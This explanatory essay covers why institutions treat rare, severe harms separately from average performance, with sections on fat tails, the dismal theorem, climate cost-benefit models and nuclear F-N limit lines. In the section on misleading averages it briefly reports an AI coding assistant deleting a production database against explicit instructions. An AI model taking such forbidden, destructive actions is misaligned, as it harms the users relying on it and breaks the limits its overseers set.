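# Rare severe harms in governance: why and how institutions treat them separately from average performance

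## Averages, rare failures and severe harm: the basic ideas

Governments, regulators and companies judge most of what they oversee by its typical results, such as the share of trains that run on time, the average return on a portfolio, or the percentage of test tasks that an AI system completes. Some harms hardly show up in these figures because they are rare, but a single one can kill thousands of people or bankrupt a firm. Familiar examples are reactor accidents, air crashes, bank failures and extreme floods. Regulators in several of these fields have written separate rules for such harms, so that a good average cannot make up for a small chance of catastrophe. People who study risk disagree about whether these rules correct a real omission or double-count harms that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already includes.

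*Average-case performance* is how well a system does over typical cases, usually reported as a mean or a pass rate. *Severity* is the size of the harm if an event happens, measured in deaths, money or another stated unit. *Expected loss* is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability multiplied by its severity. Writers on AI policy tend to call it expected harm. A 2% chance of losing $500, with nothing lost otherwise, gives an expected loss of $10, although the actual loss is always either $0 or $500.

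### Two services with the same average

Suppose two services each handle a million cases a year. In service A, 1% of cases go wrong and each failure costs $100. In service B, one case in ten million goes wrong and each failure costs $10 million.

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per failure | $100 | $10 million |
| Expected loss per case | $1 | $1 |
| Expected loss per year | $1 million | $1 million |
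| Pass rate | 99% | 99.99999% |
| Failures in a test of 10,000 cases | about 100 | none, with 99.9% probability |
| Chance of losing $10 million or more in a year | effectively zero | about 9.5% |

The manager of A can plan for losses because they vary little from year to year. About 10,000 cases fail every year, and in 19 years out of 20 the total cost is within about $20,000 of $1 million. The manager of B will probably see no loss this year or next, but has about a 63% chance of at least one disaster over ten years. An inspector who had only the test results would send A back for repairs and pass B.

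Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, described risk in a way that distinguishes two such services. In their account, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. They then sort the scenarios by damage and plot the probability of suffering at least each level of damage. For A, the yearly probability stays near 100% up to almost $1 million, then drops to zero. For B, it is 9.5% up to $10 million, then about 0.5% up to $20 million (two disasters in one year). Both curves have the same mean. Kaplan and Garrick held that the risk is the whole curve, and they called the common formula "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates a rare scenario that does great damage with a frequent one that does little.

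### Tails, thin and fat

The *tail* of a distribution of losses is its rare, extreme end. Some tails thin out faster than others. For one hypothetical hazard, the chance that an event costs more than a given amount halves with every additional $10 million, a pattern statisticians call exponential decline. Then 1 in 2 events costs more than $10 million, 1 in 4 more than $20 million, and 1 in 16 more than $40 million. For a second hazard, the chance halves each time the amount *doubles*, so 1 in 2 events costs more than $10 million, 1 in 4 more than $20 million, and 1 in 8 more than $40 million. The figures are the same at $10 million and $20 million, and someone who had seen only losses of that size could not tell which hazard they faced. At $160 million, the chance is 1 in 65,536 for the first hazard and 1 in 32 for the second.

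A distribution is *fat-tailed* when the probability of extreme losses falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows, as it does under the doubling rule. (Usage varies. Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, a survey of environmental economics, keep "fat" for tails about as slow as the doubling rule and call the ones in between "heavy".)

Human height has a thin tail. If the tallest person you have ever met was two metres tall, the next to break that record will be a little taller, but certainly not four metres. Hurricane damage is different, as Cooke, Nieboer and Misiewicz (2011) point out in *Fat-Tailed Distributions*. Before 2005 the most costly US hurricane was Andrew, at $41.5 billion in 2011 dollars, and then Katrina cost $91 billion. The size of that jump depends on how one adjusts past damage for growth in the property in a storm's path. On the adjusted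 figures that Conte and Kelly cite, Katrina cost only 10% more than the second most costly hurricane. They still reject a thin tail, because the bell curve that best fits US hurricane damage implies that 1% of storms should cost more than $31.1 billion, and three of the last 71 storms through 2017 did.

Fat tails also make the average loss hard to estimate. Under the doubling rule, the expected loss is infinite unless something caps the damage, and a running average of past losses will drift upwards as the record grows. Real losses do have caps, but the cap may be far larger than any loss in the data. Service B's losses are not fat-tailed, because no single failure there can cost more than $10 million. A harm can be rare and severe without having a fat tail, and some of the arguments for special treatment depend on whether it has one.

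### Three ways an average misleads

**A pass rate counts failures but ignores their severity.** Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as editing code or issuing refunds. Developers mostly compare them by their mean success rate on test tasks, which does not distinguish a harmless formatting error from the deletion of someone's files. One of the paper's examples is an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. More testing does not solve the problem, because the score does not record severity.

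**The sample is too small to contain the rare case.** Here the evaluator may record severity perfectly well and simply have nothing severe to record. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets for language models typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while the models in public use process billions a day. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* adds that for some catastrophic behaviours even billions of samples might not contain one instance. (How many clean trials it would take to *prove* a failure rare is a question for the discussion of testing.)

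Institutions sometimes give little weight to a rare case even after it occurs. Cooke and colleagues report that actuaries at the US National Flood Insurance Program gave the 2005 results, which included hurricanes Katrina, Rita and Wilma, a weight of 1% when they computed the historical average behind their rates. The actuaries said they wanted to reflect 2005 without letting it overwhelm the earlier experience. This is reasonable if 2005 was an anomaly, but a bad mistake if flood losses are fat-tailed and such years are a normal part of the distribution.

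**An accurate average can hide a loss from which a firm cannot recover.** Suppose the firm that runs service B knows its expected loss exactly, $1 million a year, and has $5 million in the bank. It can afford the average loss, but the first disaster bankrupts it, so it doesn't survive to see the good years that were supposed to balance the bad one. A loss from which a person, firm or society cannot recover is called *ruin*. Haimes (1992) notes in *Risk of Extreme Events and the Fallacy of the Expected Value* that a manager cares about the particular case at hand, not the average over all similar cases. The number of similar cases matters, though. If a hundred firms each ran a service like B and shared the losses, they would face about ten disasters a year, each firm would pay about $1 million a year, and its position would be much more like A's.

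### How scale turns the rare into the routine

If each use of a system fails with probability *p*, it goes well with probability 1 − *p*. If the uses are independent, all *n* of them go well with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. So the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a system has a one-in-a-million chance of failure per use and is used a million times a day, the chance of a day with no failure is 0.999999 to the power of a million, or about 37%. The chance of at least one failure is therefore about 63% over a day and 99.9% over a week. As a rule of thumb, once the number of uses, *n*, passes 1/*p*, where *p* is the chance of failure per use, the operator should expect the failure and plan for it. The expected loss per case is the same at a thousand uses as at a billion, so an institution that looks only at that figure will not notice that a failure has become likely.

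Jones and colleagues use a more general version for language models, in which each query has its own probability of failure, *p*. The probability of at least one failure is then 1 minus the product of all the (1 − *p*) terms. The few queries with the largest probabilities often account for much of the risk. Both versions assume that one failure does not make another more likely. When a shared cause, such as a faulty software update, breaks many cases at once, failures bunch together, so more days have no failures but some days are much worse. A service that looked like A then starts to behave like B.

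AI systems now operate at a scale where this arithmetic matters. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) considers more than a billion users running agents at the same time, where even a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance can occur many times. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) observe that safety training often makes a bad output improbable but not impossible, so developers may never see in testing the outputs that users will encounter.

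OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this came to over a million people a week, as Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) reported. The figure counts people in distress, and the number of bad answers is some unknown fraction of it. OpenAI also warned that its estimates might change materially, since detecting rare events always involves some false alarms. But the company has to handle a situation that arises for one or two users in a thousand well every day.

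### What "separate treatment" can mean

People who want institutions to treat rare severe harms separately may be asking for quite different things.

The mildest form of separate treatment is a separate measurement. Haimes proposed reporting the ordinary mean alongside a conditional expectation, which is the average loss *given* that things have gone badly. For the two services, the average loss given a failure is $100 in A and $10 million in B. OpenAI tests its models on conversations that it has picked because they are likely to go wrong. On more than 1,000 hard conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 gave compliant answers 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI says that error rates on these deliberately difficult tests do not represent ordinary traffic.

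A safety score that is reported separately from average performance can still be an average itself. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would still score well. Yet their safety score multiplies the rate of violations by their mean severity, with 0.25 for a minor violation and 1 for a grave one, and subtracts the result from 1. An agent that commits minor violations in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits grave violations in 1%. They credit this approach to Kaplan and Garrick, who had objected to multiplying the two quantities in this way. They also report the number of violations at each level of severity, which distinguishes the two agents.

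A separate limit goes further because it can rule something out. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which an aircraft's punctuality does not help it meet. Suppose a regulator allowed each service at most a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million loss. Service A would pass, but Service B would have to cut its failure rate about tenfold, to one case in a hundred million, even though its expected loss was already no higher than A's.

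Separate money is set aside to pay for a harm if it happens, without making the harm less likely. The firm behind B could hold $10 million in reserve or buy insurance. Banks and insurers size such reserves with measures called value at risk and expected shortfall. A separate authority to stop lets a person or body halt an activity on evidence of danger, whatever its average record. For example, an aviation regulator can ground a type of aircraft that has flown safely many thousands of times.

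### Whether expected loss is enough

All four cost something, and one school of thought holds that none of them is needed if an institution calculates expected loss properly, because expected loss already includes severity. Suppose a safeguard costing $3 a case would end service B's disasters. It would save $1 a case in expected losses, so the firm should not buy it. But if a disaster would also bankrupt the firm and leave its customers with another $25 million in losses, the true severity is $35 million, the expected loss is $3.50 a case, and the safeguard is worth buying. On this view, the original figure was wrong, and the firm should correct it and keep the method.

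Kaplan and Garrick's argument is weaker evidence against this position than it may seem, because they were defining risk, and someone who has the whole curve can still decide by its mean. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives reasons that bear more directly on decisions. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) gives three reasons for guarding against worst-case scenarios: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and risk differs from uncertainty, where nobody can state the probabilities with confidence. Someone who believes in a single measure can accept the first two, since they describe people who calculate expected value badly or do not act on it. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) adds a separate reason for harms that cannot be undone.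 When regulators do not know how large or likely such a harm is, it can be worth paying to keep open the option of preventing it later. In principle, an expected-value calculation could include this too, as the price of an option.

Uncertainty about the failure rate is harder to account for in an expected-loss calculation. If service B's true failure rate were one in a million instead of one in ten million, its expected loss would be $10 a case, yet a test of 10,000 cases would still find no failures 99 times out of 100. The calculation therefore depends on a failure rate that the firm cannot check with such a test.

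One response is to stop relying on the number and choose the option with the least bad worst case, a rule called maximin. According to *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, removing the worst case can impose high costs and risks of its own, throw away large benefits, or create new dangers that are just as uncertain. If the firm's probabilities are right, banning service B would prevent a $10 million loss about once a decade, but it would also end any benefit people get from the service in the roughly one million cases a year that go well.

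## The case for one measure: put rare harms into the expected loss

Economists who defend cost-benefit analysis mostly agree that institutions neglect rare disasters, but they blame bad arithmetic and not the use of expected loss.

### One currency for every risk

Suppose a government has $100 million to spend on safety. It can rebuild dangerous road junctions, at a cost of $2 million per death prevented, or reinforce a dam whose collapse would kill 10,000 people. The dam has a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing during its remaining life, and reinforcement would eliminate that risk. If either project would take the whole budget, the road work saves 50 lives and the dam work saves 10 in expectation. A rule that put dams first because their failures are catastrophic would save 40 fewer lives on average. But if reinforcing the dam cost only $10 million, or $1 million per expected death prevented,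 the same calculation would put the dam first. The government could then spend the other $90 million on roads and save 55 lives in expectation.

With a single measure, regulators also don't have to decide where "catastrophic" begins. Suppose special limits apply to any plant that could kill 100 people or more. A plant that could kill 99 would be exempt, and a company could replace one plant that could kill 120 with two that could kill 60 each, perhaps without making anyone safer. Expected loss has no such threshold, and analysts who think deaths in a large disaster deserve extra weight can add that weight to the sum. Expected loss also allows comparisons between very different hazards, which is part of its appeal to people who want to set AI risk thresholds in terms of expected harm.

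Institutions often do seem to miscalculate expected loss. The US flood insurance actuaries who gave the 2005 hurricane season a weight of 1% were computing an average, probably badly. In climate economics, Weitzman (2009) complained in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that most models of climate and growth treated central forecasts of damage as if they were certain. The few modellers who included uncertainty cut off the extreme tail at an arbitrary point.

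One objection is that losing nearly everything once is worse than losing a little many times. Economists handle this by adding up welfare instead of dollars. In a common version, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/*c*^η, where *c* is consumption (what a person has to live on) and η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, a dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved. Suppose a household lives on $100,000 a year and faces a 1% chance of losing 90% of it. The expected loss is $900, but with η = 2 the household should be willing to pay about $8,300 to eliminate the risk. The welfare measure therefore gives the severe harm about nine times its dollar weight without a separate rule.

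### What US guidance asks agencies to calculate

US federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993. The White House budget office, OMB, explains how in Circular A-4, issued in 2003. According to Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough*, OMB finished a revision in November 2023, but the Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025, so the 2003 text applies again. The revision had set a default discount rate of 2% a year and recommended that agencies take a global perspective, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Both changes would have mattered for worldwide disasters far in the future. At 2%, a loss of $1 billion a century from now counts as about $138 million today. At the 2003 text's rates of 3% and 7%, it counts as $52 million and about $1 million.

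The 2003 guidance offers agencies little help with catastrophes. In Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), the legal scholar Daniel Farber called it vague and doubted that it was state of the art even when it was new. He explains in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2022) that the standard techniques work when an agency can quantify the probabilities with reasonable confidence. Agencies often cannot do so for events that are unprecedented, such as climate tipping points or runaway AI, or extremely rare, such as global pandemics from novel viruses. Leaving those events out can seriously skew the result.

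Agencies can also undervalue risks that they *can* quantify. Regulatory analyses are generally risk-neutral, so they would value the household's danger above at $900 rather than $8,300. Mondaq's *Why Is Risk Aversion Unaccounted for in Environmental Policy Evaluations* accepts risk neutrality where only the regulation's own costs and benefits are uncertain, since a large population shares them. But a rule that reduces a danger people already face, such as catastrophic climate change, also gives them something like insurance. The Circular does not distinguish between the two cases, and agencies usually leave out the insurance value.

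A defender of cost-benefit analysis would say that OMB should rewrite the guidance. Recent practice has moved the other way. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said it would stop putting a dollar value on the health harms that people avoid when air pollution falls, saying that the dollar figures had conveyed more certainty than was warranted. The agency will still quantify the emissions reductions, but regulators can't compare benefits in tons directly with costs in dollars. The EPA's reason would apply much more strongly to catastrophes, whose probabilities are far less certain than the effects of ordinary air pollution. A single measure works only as long as regulators are willing to put harms into dollars, even when the conversion is a rough guess.

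### The dismal theorem

Weitzman's main argument is harder to answer with better arithmetic. In a result he called the dismal theorem, he showed that an analyst can calculate expected welfare correctly and still get an infinite answer, or a finite one that depends almost entirely on a guess.

The model has two dates, the present and roughly two centuries from now. Consumption today is 1, and future consumption, after subtracting climate damage, is *C*. Weitzman writes its logarithm, *Y* = ln *C*, as *Y* = μ + *sZ*, where μ is the average, *Z* is a random shock of standard size and *s* scales the shock. *s* roughly corresponds to climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Nobody knows *s*, so forecasters must infer it from a limited number of observations, *n*, and a prior belief whose weight on large values of *s* falls as *s*^−*k*.

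Uncertainty about the scale fattens the tail of the forecast. Suppose *s* is known to be 1 and the shock follows a bell curve. The probability of an outcome at least six units below the average is then about one in a billion. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that *s* is really 3. In that case, six units is only two standard deviations, and the probability of a fall at least that large is 2.3%. The overall probability is about 1 in 440, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that *s* is 3. Weitzman lets *s* take any positive value. The probability density of *Y* then falls in the tail only as a power of the distance from the average, with exponent *n* + *k*. More data makes the tail thinner, but it stays fat for any finite amount of data, because extreme events are rare in the data too.

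The argument also depends on risk aversion. With the welfare function from the household example, an extra unit of future consumption is worth *C*^−η, which equals e^(−η*Y*). As *Y* falls, that value grows exponentially, while the probability shrinks only as a power. With η = 2, an average of zero and a tail exponent of 10, the tail formula has the probability density dropping by a factor of about 1,000 between *Y* = −1 and *Y* = −2 (consumption at 37% and 14% of today's level). The value of an extra unit rises only about sevenfold, so the worse outcome contributes less to the total. Between −10 and −20, the density again drops by a factor of about 1,000, but the value rises by a factor of 485 million. Far enough into the tail, each worse outcome adds more than the one before, so the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that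 people today should give up almost everything to guarantee their descendants a little more.

Weitzman did not take the infinite result literally, and he made it finite by putting a floor under consumption, a starvation level below which society in effect dies. He tied the floor to something like the *value of a statistical life*, the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death. For individuals, that value is very roughly 100 times annual consumption, so a person would give up about 1% of a year's consumption to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. With η = 2, a multiple of 100 puts the floor at about 1% of today's consumption.

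The relevant value here, however, is that of civilisation, or perhaps of life on Earth, and nobody has measured it. Weitzman tried 1,000. With that figure and a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe, society should be willing to give up 83% of its consumption to avoid the catastrophe. A value of 100 gives 33%. As the assumed value rises, the price of future consumption in the theorem rises without limit. The floor therefore makes the answer finite but also largely determines it.

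A simpler example without risk aversion shows the same dependence. Suppose the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is *x*^−0.5, for any *x* above 1, so that half of losses exceed 4 and one in a hundred exceeds 10,000. If losses are capped at *M*, so that anything larger counts as *M*, the mean loss is 2√*M* − 1. The mean is 199 with a cap of 10,000 and 1,999 with a cap of a million. Raising the cap makes the mean about ten times larger, even though 99% of losses are unchanged. Past losses may not help much in choosing the cap, since a record of 100 losses has a 37% chance of containing none above 10,000. With a thin tail, the choice would hardly matter. If the chance of exceeding a given loss halved with every additional 10 units, the mean would be about 14 under either cap.

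### How likely is the catastrophe?

To show that the theorem might matter in practice, Weitzman estimated the probability of extreme warming. He started from 22 studies of climate sensitivity that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had cited in 2007. On average, they gave a 5% chance that sensitivity was above 7°C, and he read their tails as implying about a 1% chance that it was above 10°C. He then allowed for warming that releases more greenhouse gases, for example from thawing permafrost, and rounded the results to a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, over about two centuries.

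Weitzman called these figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates" and said they did not rest on hard science. He thought this helped his case, because under the theorem, greater uncertainty about the tail is more reason to worry. But their crudeness also makes the 5% and 1% poor evidence for any particular climate policy, and people who quote them as forecasts are misusing them.

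Weitzman looked case by case at how much people already know about each frightening scenario, to avoid concluding that vagueness alone justifies unlimited spending on all of them. Astronomers know a lot about asteroid orbits and past collisions, so the probability of a large impact is tiny and fairly well established. He put it at about one ten-thousandth of his 1% figure for climate over the same period. For genetically modified crops, he argued that natural selection has already tried out countless mutations, which makes a takeover by an engineered gene implausible. Nothing comparable limits the outcome of adding greenhouse gases this fast. Weitzman admitted that his ranking of these risks might be "little more than raw intuition".

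### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus built DICE, the oldest and best-known model combining the climate with the economy, and Weitzman's criticism covered his work among others. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, offers a practical test for whether a problem is dismal. Suppose a building code that considers only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance per year keeps houses 100 metres from a fault. Analysts then repeat the calculation with earthquakes down to 0.1%, then 0.01%, and so on. If the recommended distance levels off, the tail may matter a good deal, but cost-benefit analysis still works. If the distance rises to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, and never levels off, there is no best distance.

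Nordhaus argued that the second pattern occurs only under very special conditions, one of which is that welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under that assumption, a society would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance of a collision, even 1 in 10^20. No society behaves this way, and it is hard to see why one should.

The other condition is a very fat tail. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the theorem holds only if risk aversion, η, exceeds 1 + *k*, where *k* now describes how quickly the probability of very low *consumption* falls off. He estimated *k* from collapses of output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and got about 4.2 for all the disasters and 2.4 for declines of more than 70%. Even with *k* = 3, η would have to exceed 4, twice the figure Weitzman used. In Weitzman's own version, any positive risk aversion is enough,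 because the fat tail applies to the logarithm of consumption, which makes near-total collapse far more likely. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the fat tail applies to consumption or to its logarithm, a modelling choice that few readers would notice.

The historical record is useful evidence about how badly a national economy can fail, but weaker evidence about a global failure, since the countries in the sample could still trade with the rest of the world or receive aid from it. Separately, Nordhaus used 400,000 years of ice-core data from Vostok in Antarctica to put an upper limit on climate sensitivity of about 12°C per doubling of carbon dioxide, which would rule out an endless tail. He also objected to averaging the upper limits of the 22 studies. When a precise study and an imprecise one measure the same thing, combining their data gives a limit close to the precise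 one, whereas averaging their limits gives one that is far too high. He concluded that nobody had yet found a "loaded gun", though analysts should keep looking for one.

Weitzman (2009) had already answered an earlier version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He granted that it wasn't clear how best to combine the studies, but said that a 2% chance of extreme warming instead of 5% would still disturb him. A limit on temperature does not help much either, because nobody knows how bad 12°C would be. Modellers usually extend a damage formula that fits two or three degrees of warming to much higher temperatures, where formulas that fit the low end equally well give enormously different results. Weitzman said the infinity was easy to remove, but removing it leaves a large number whose size depends on exactly how the analyst cuts the tail.

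He also limited his criticism to the impression of precision in standard analyses of climate change. Most cost-benefit analyses, he wrote, concern projects with limited exposure to disaster and have thin tails. The case for one measure therefore still holds for the dam, the road junctions and nearly everything else a regulator sees in an ordinary year.

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviewed the criticisms and sided partly with each economist. Nordhaus had pointed out that the theorem contains no policy choice, so Millner added one, spending on emissions cuts that make extreme warming less likely. The answer can still be infinite. If damages grow as the square of temperature, as in DICE, and the temperature tail falls as the inverse square, the answer is finite only if η is below 1.5. With a steeper damage formula that Weitzman proposed, η must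 be below 1.15.

The criticism of the welfare function did hold up. Millner showed that a somewhat more general family of functions always gives finite answers, and that the tail then makes little difference to policy for plausible settings. Choosing a function still means judging how bad the collapse of a society would be compared with ordinary losses, which climate data cannot settle. People who want a single measure have to make that judgment before they can apply it to the worst cases.

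### Testing the models for fat tails

Economists can check whether the theorem describes the models that governments use. In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol (2022) examined three of these models, DICE, FUND and PAGE. The Obama administration had used them to estimate the *social cost of carbon*, the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Anthoff and Tol estimated the *tail index* of each model's results, which is higher when the tail is thinner. If the index is below 1, the distribution has no finite mean, so an expected loss does not exist. If it is between 1 and 2, the mean exists but the variance does not, so estimates of the mean converge slowly.

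The working paper by Anthoff and Tol (2021) gives results from 100,000 runs of each model with randomly drawn inputs. The table shows one of their six estimators, with η = 1, at three rates for discounting the welfare of future people.

| Model | Tail index at 0.1% a year | At 1% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 6.6 | 9.0 | 17.1 |
| FUND | 0.54 | 0.62 | 3.5 |
| PAGE | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

DICE and PAGE have thin tails at every discount rate. FUND has no finite mean at the two lower rates, so the theorem holds there. Its mean is finite at 3%, though three of the other estimators put its tail index between 1.2 and 1.4, too low for a finite variance. The result at 1% is also less firm, because these FUND figures give more weight to losses in poor countries, and without that weighting the index is almost exactly 1, the threshold for a finite mean. Heavier discounting thins FUND's tail because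 the worst outcomes lie furthest in the future.

Anthoff and Tol trace the difference between DICE and FUND to how each model applies damage to income. In DICE, damage reduces income proportionally, so income approaches zero only as damage grows without limit. FUND subtracts damage from income and can reduce it to zero. PAGE also subtracts damage, but its builders drew the uncertain inputs from distributions with fixed minimums and maximums. Its thin tail therefore depends partly on a cap they chose, which is the kind of dependence Weitzman described.

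*Climate Policy Under Fat-Tailed Risk* (2011) found something similar in DICE using a different method. The best carbon tax rose as climate sensitivity became more uncertain, but the increase did not accelerate in the way the theorem implies. This is not very surprising, because DICE's tail is so thin.

Anthoff and Tol also examined 2,786 published estimates of the social cost of carbon from 148 papers. The tail index was slightly above 1, too close to 1 to rule out an infinite mean, and the published version calls this "qualified support" for the theorem. This result is a good reason to distrust an average of published estimates. It is weaker evidence about the climate, because the spread of the estimates reflects economists' choices about discounting and damages as well as uncertainty about the world. Likewise, the model runs can show what their builders assumed about the tail but not whether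 those assumptions were right.

### When several catastrophes compete for the same money

Evaluating disasters one at a time can go wrong even when the answers are finite and the probabilities are agreed. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show this in *Averting Catastrophes* with two catastrophes that are certain to happen at a future date unless society prevents them. Each would halve consumption, and both together would cut it to a quarter. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and at the future date. Society would pay up to 40% to prevent either one if the other were still coming, so each project passes its own cost-benefit test.

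With η = 2, welfare at each date is −1 divided by consumption, and total welfare is the undiscounted sum over the two dates.

| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

The best choice is to prevent one catastrophe and accept the other. Paying for the first project leaves society poorer today, so further sacrifices hurt more. The second project is then worth only 33% of remaining consumption but costs 35%. The amounts society would pay to avoid each catastrophe alone add up to 80% of its consumption, but it would pay only 60% to avoid both.

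The interaction also works in the other direction. Society would pay 33% to prevent one of the two catastrophes if it were the only threat, but 40% if the other threatened too. An analyst who studies climate change alone may therefore underestimate what it is worth to prevent a climate disaster, and then overestimate what society should spend on all its disasters together. Starting with the worst catastrophe and working down the list isn't safe either. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes where preventing the first has by far the largest benefit relative to its cost, yet the best policy is to prevent only the second and third.

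Martin and Pindyck use one measure of welfare to find the right answer, so their result is compatible with using a single measure. It is an argument against giving each hazard to a separate agency with its own test, and setting a separate safety limit for each hazard could lead to the same overspending. The effect is negligible for a single dam, because the cost is too small to change how much everyone else has to live on. It matters when projects are large relative to the whole economy, or when many small ones together take a large share of it.

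## The case for limits: the worse the outcome, the rarer it must be

Safety engineers tend to work in the opposite order from economists. They first decide how often each grade of harm may happen, allowing the worst grades least often, and then design the plant or aircraft to stay within those limits. They do this because an engineer designing a backup pump for a reactor, for example, needs to know how reliable the pump has to be, and a measure of national welfare is little help with that.

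Besides being convenient, a ceiling on frequency doesn't require the analyst to put a price on a death, let alone on a civilisation, so the analyst avoids the guess that dominated Weitzman's answer. It also gives people who live beside a plant protection that doesn't shrink when the plant becomes more profitable. But someone has to choose the ceilings, and designers have to show that they meet a frequency such as once in a million years, which nobody can observe.

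### Farmer's line

F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority published the best-known early version of this idea in 1967. Regulators at the time mostly asked whether a reactor could withstand specific hypothetical accidents, or whether it was far enough from a town. Farmer proposed estimating how often accidents of each size would happen. He measured size by the amount of iodine-131, a radioactive product of the fuel, that an accident released, in curies (a unit of radioactivity).

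He then drew a line on a graph of frequency against release, with both scales logarithmic, and treated accidents above it as unacceptable. Griesmeyer and Okrent, in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, give its slope as −1.5, so a release ten times larger has to be about 32 times rarer. For example, if the limit for 1,000 curies were once in 1,000 years, it would be once in 32,000 years for 10,000 curies and once in a million years for 100,000. Farmer also suggested an overall target of fewer than 0.01 premature deaths per reactor per year.

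Someone who cared only about expected loss would use a slope of −1, which keeps frequency times size constant along the line. Farmer first explained his idea with a line like that and then proposed the steeper one, according to Momal (2014), in *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion*. Later British papers went back to −1. (The choice turns on whether one large disaster is worse than the same harm spread out, which is a dispute of its own.)

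Cox and Baybutt (1982) also objected that Farmer's line limits each accident sequence separately, so it cannot adequately account for total risk. On the round-number line above, a pipe break that released 10,000 curies once in 10,000 years would happen more than three times as often as allowed. But if the analyst listed breaks in five sections of the pipe as five accidents, each expected once in 50,000 years, all five would pass even though the plant was just as dangerous.

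Munera and Yadigaroglu (1986) replied that Farmer's line is a probability density, which describes how likelihood is spread over releases of different sizes, and that the overall risk is then easy to calculate. Their reading works if the regulator applies the ceiling to all the accidents in a size band together. Under one such scheme, proposed to Canada's nuclear regulator in 1978, designers would add up the frequencies of all the accidents in each band of radiation dose and compare the sum with the ceiling for that band.

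The slope also determines whether the total permitted harm has a ceiling. With a slope of −1.5, the limit allows each tenfold band of releases to contribute only 32% as much expected harm as the band below it, so the total never exceeds about 1.5 times the first band's contribution. With a slope of −1, every band may contribute the same amount. The permitted total then keeps growing as the analyst includes larger accidents, so someone has to decide the largest size to include.

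### F-N curves

Cox and Baybutt preferred a cumulative curve, like the one Kaplan and Garrick used to describe risk. When the harm is deaths, engineers call it an *F-N curve*. For each number *N*, it shows how often per year an activity causes *N* or more deaths. The analyst calculates it by adding up accident frequencies, starting with the most severe accidents. The regulator draws a *limit line* on the same graph to set the maximum frequency allowed, which falls as severity rises. The plant passes if its whole curve is below the line.

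This example uses an invented chemical plant with three possible accidents. The frequency limit is 10^−3/*N*² a year, where *N* is the number of deaths. Frequencies are given per 100 million years to avoid strings of zeros.

| Accident | Deaths (*N*) | Frequency of this accident | Frequency of *N* or more deaths | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 10 | 500 | 543 | 1,000 |
| Explosion | 50 | 35 | 43 | 40 |
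| Toxic cloud | 100 | 8 | 8 | 10 |

Each accident on its own is below the limit for its size, but the plant still fails because accidents that kill 50 or more people happen 43 times per 100 million years and the limit is 40. Splitting the explosion into several smaller entries would not help, since the analyst would add them back together.

Adding up the curve's height at every whole number of deaths gives the expected loss, which for this plant is about one death every 13,000 years. Two-thirds of that comes from the fire, which is well within the limit. An economist with money to spend on making the plant safer would probably look at the fire first, but applying the limit line would mean spending the money on the explosion and the toxic cloud.

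The slope of the limit line determines how much rarer a worse accident must be. The limit 10^−3/*N*², which has a slope of −2, allows accidents with 10 or more deaths at a rate of up to 10^−5 a year (once in 100,000 years), and accidents with 100 or more at up to 10^−7 (once in 10 million years). A line with a slope of −1 through the same first point allows accidents with 100 or more deaths at up to 10^−6 a year, ten times as often. For 1,000 or more deaths, it allows one accident in 10 million years, compared with one in a billion years under the steeper line, a difference of a factor of 100.

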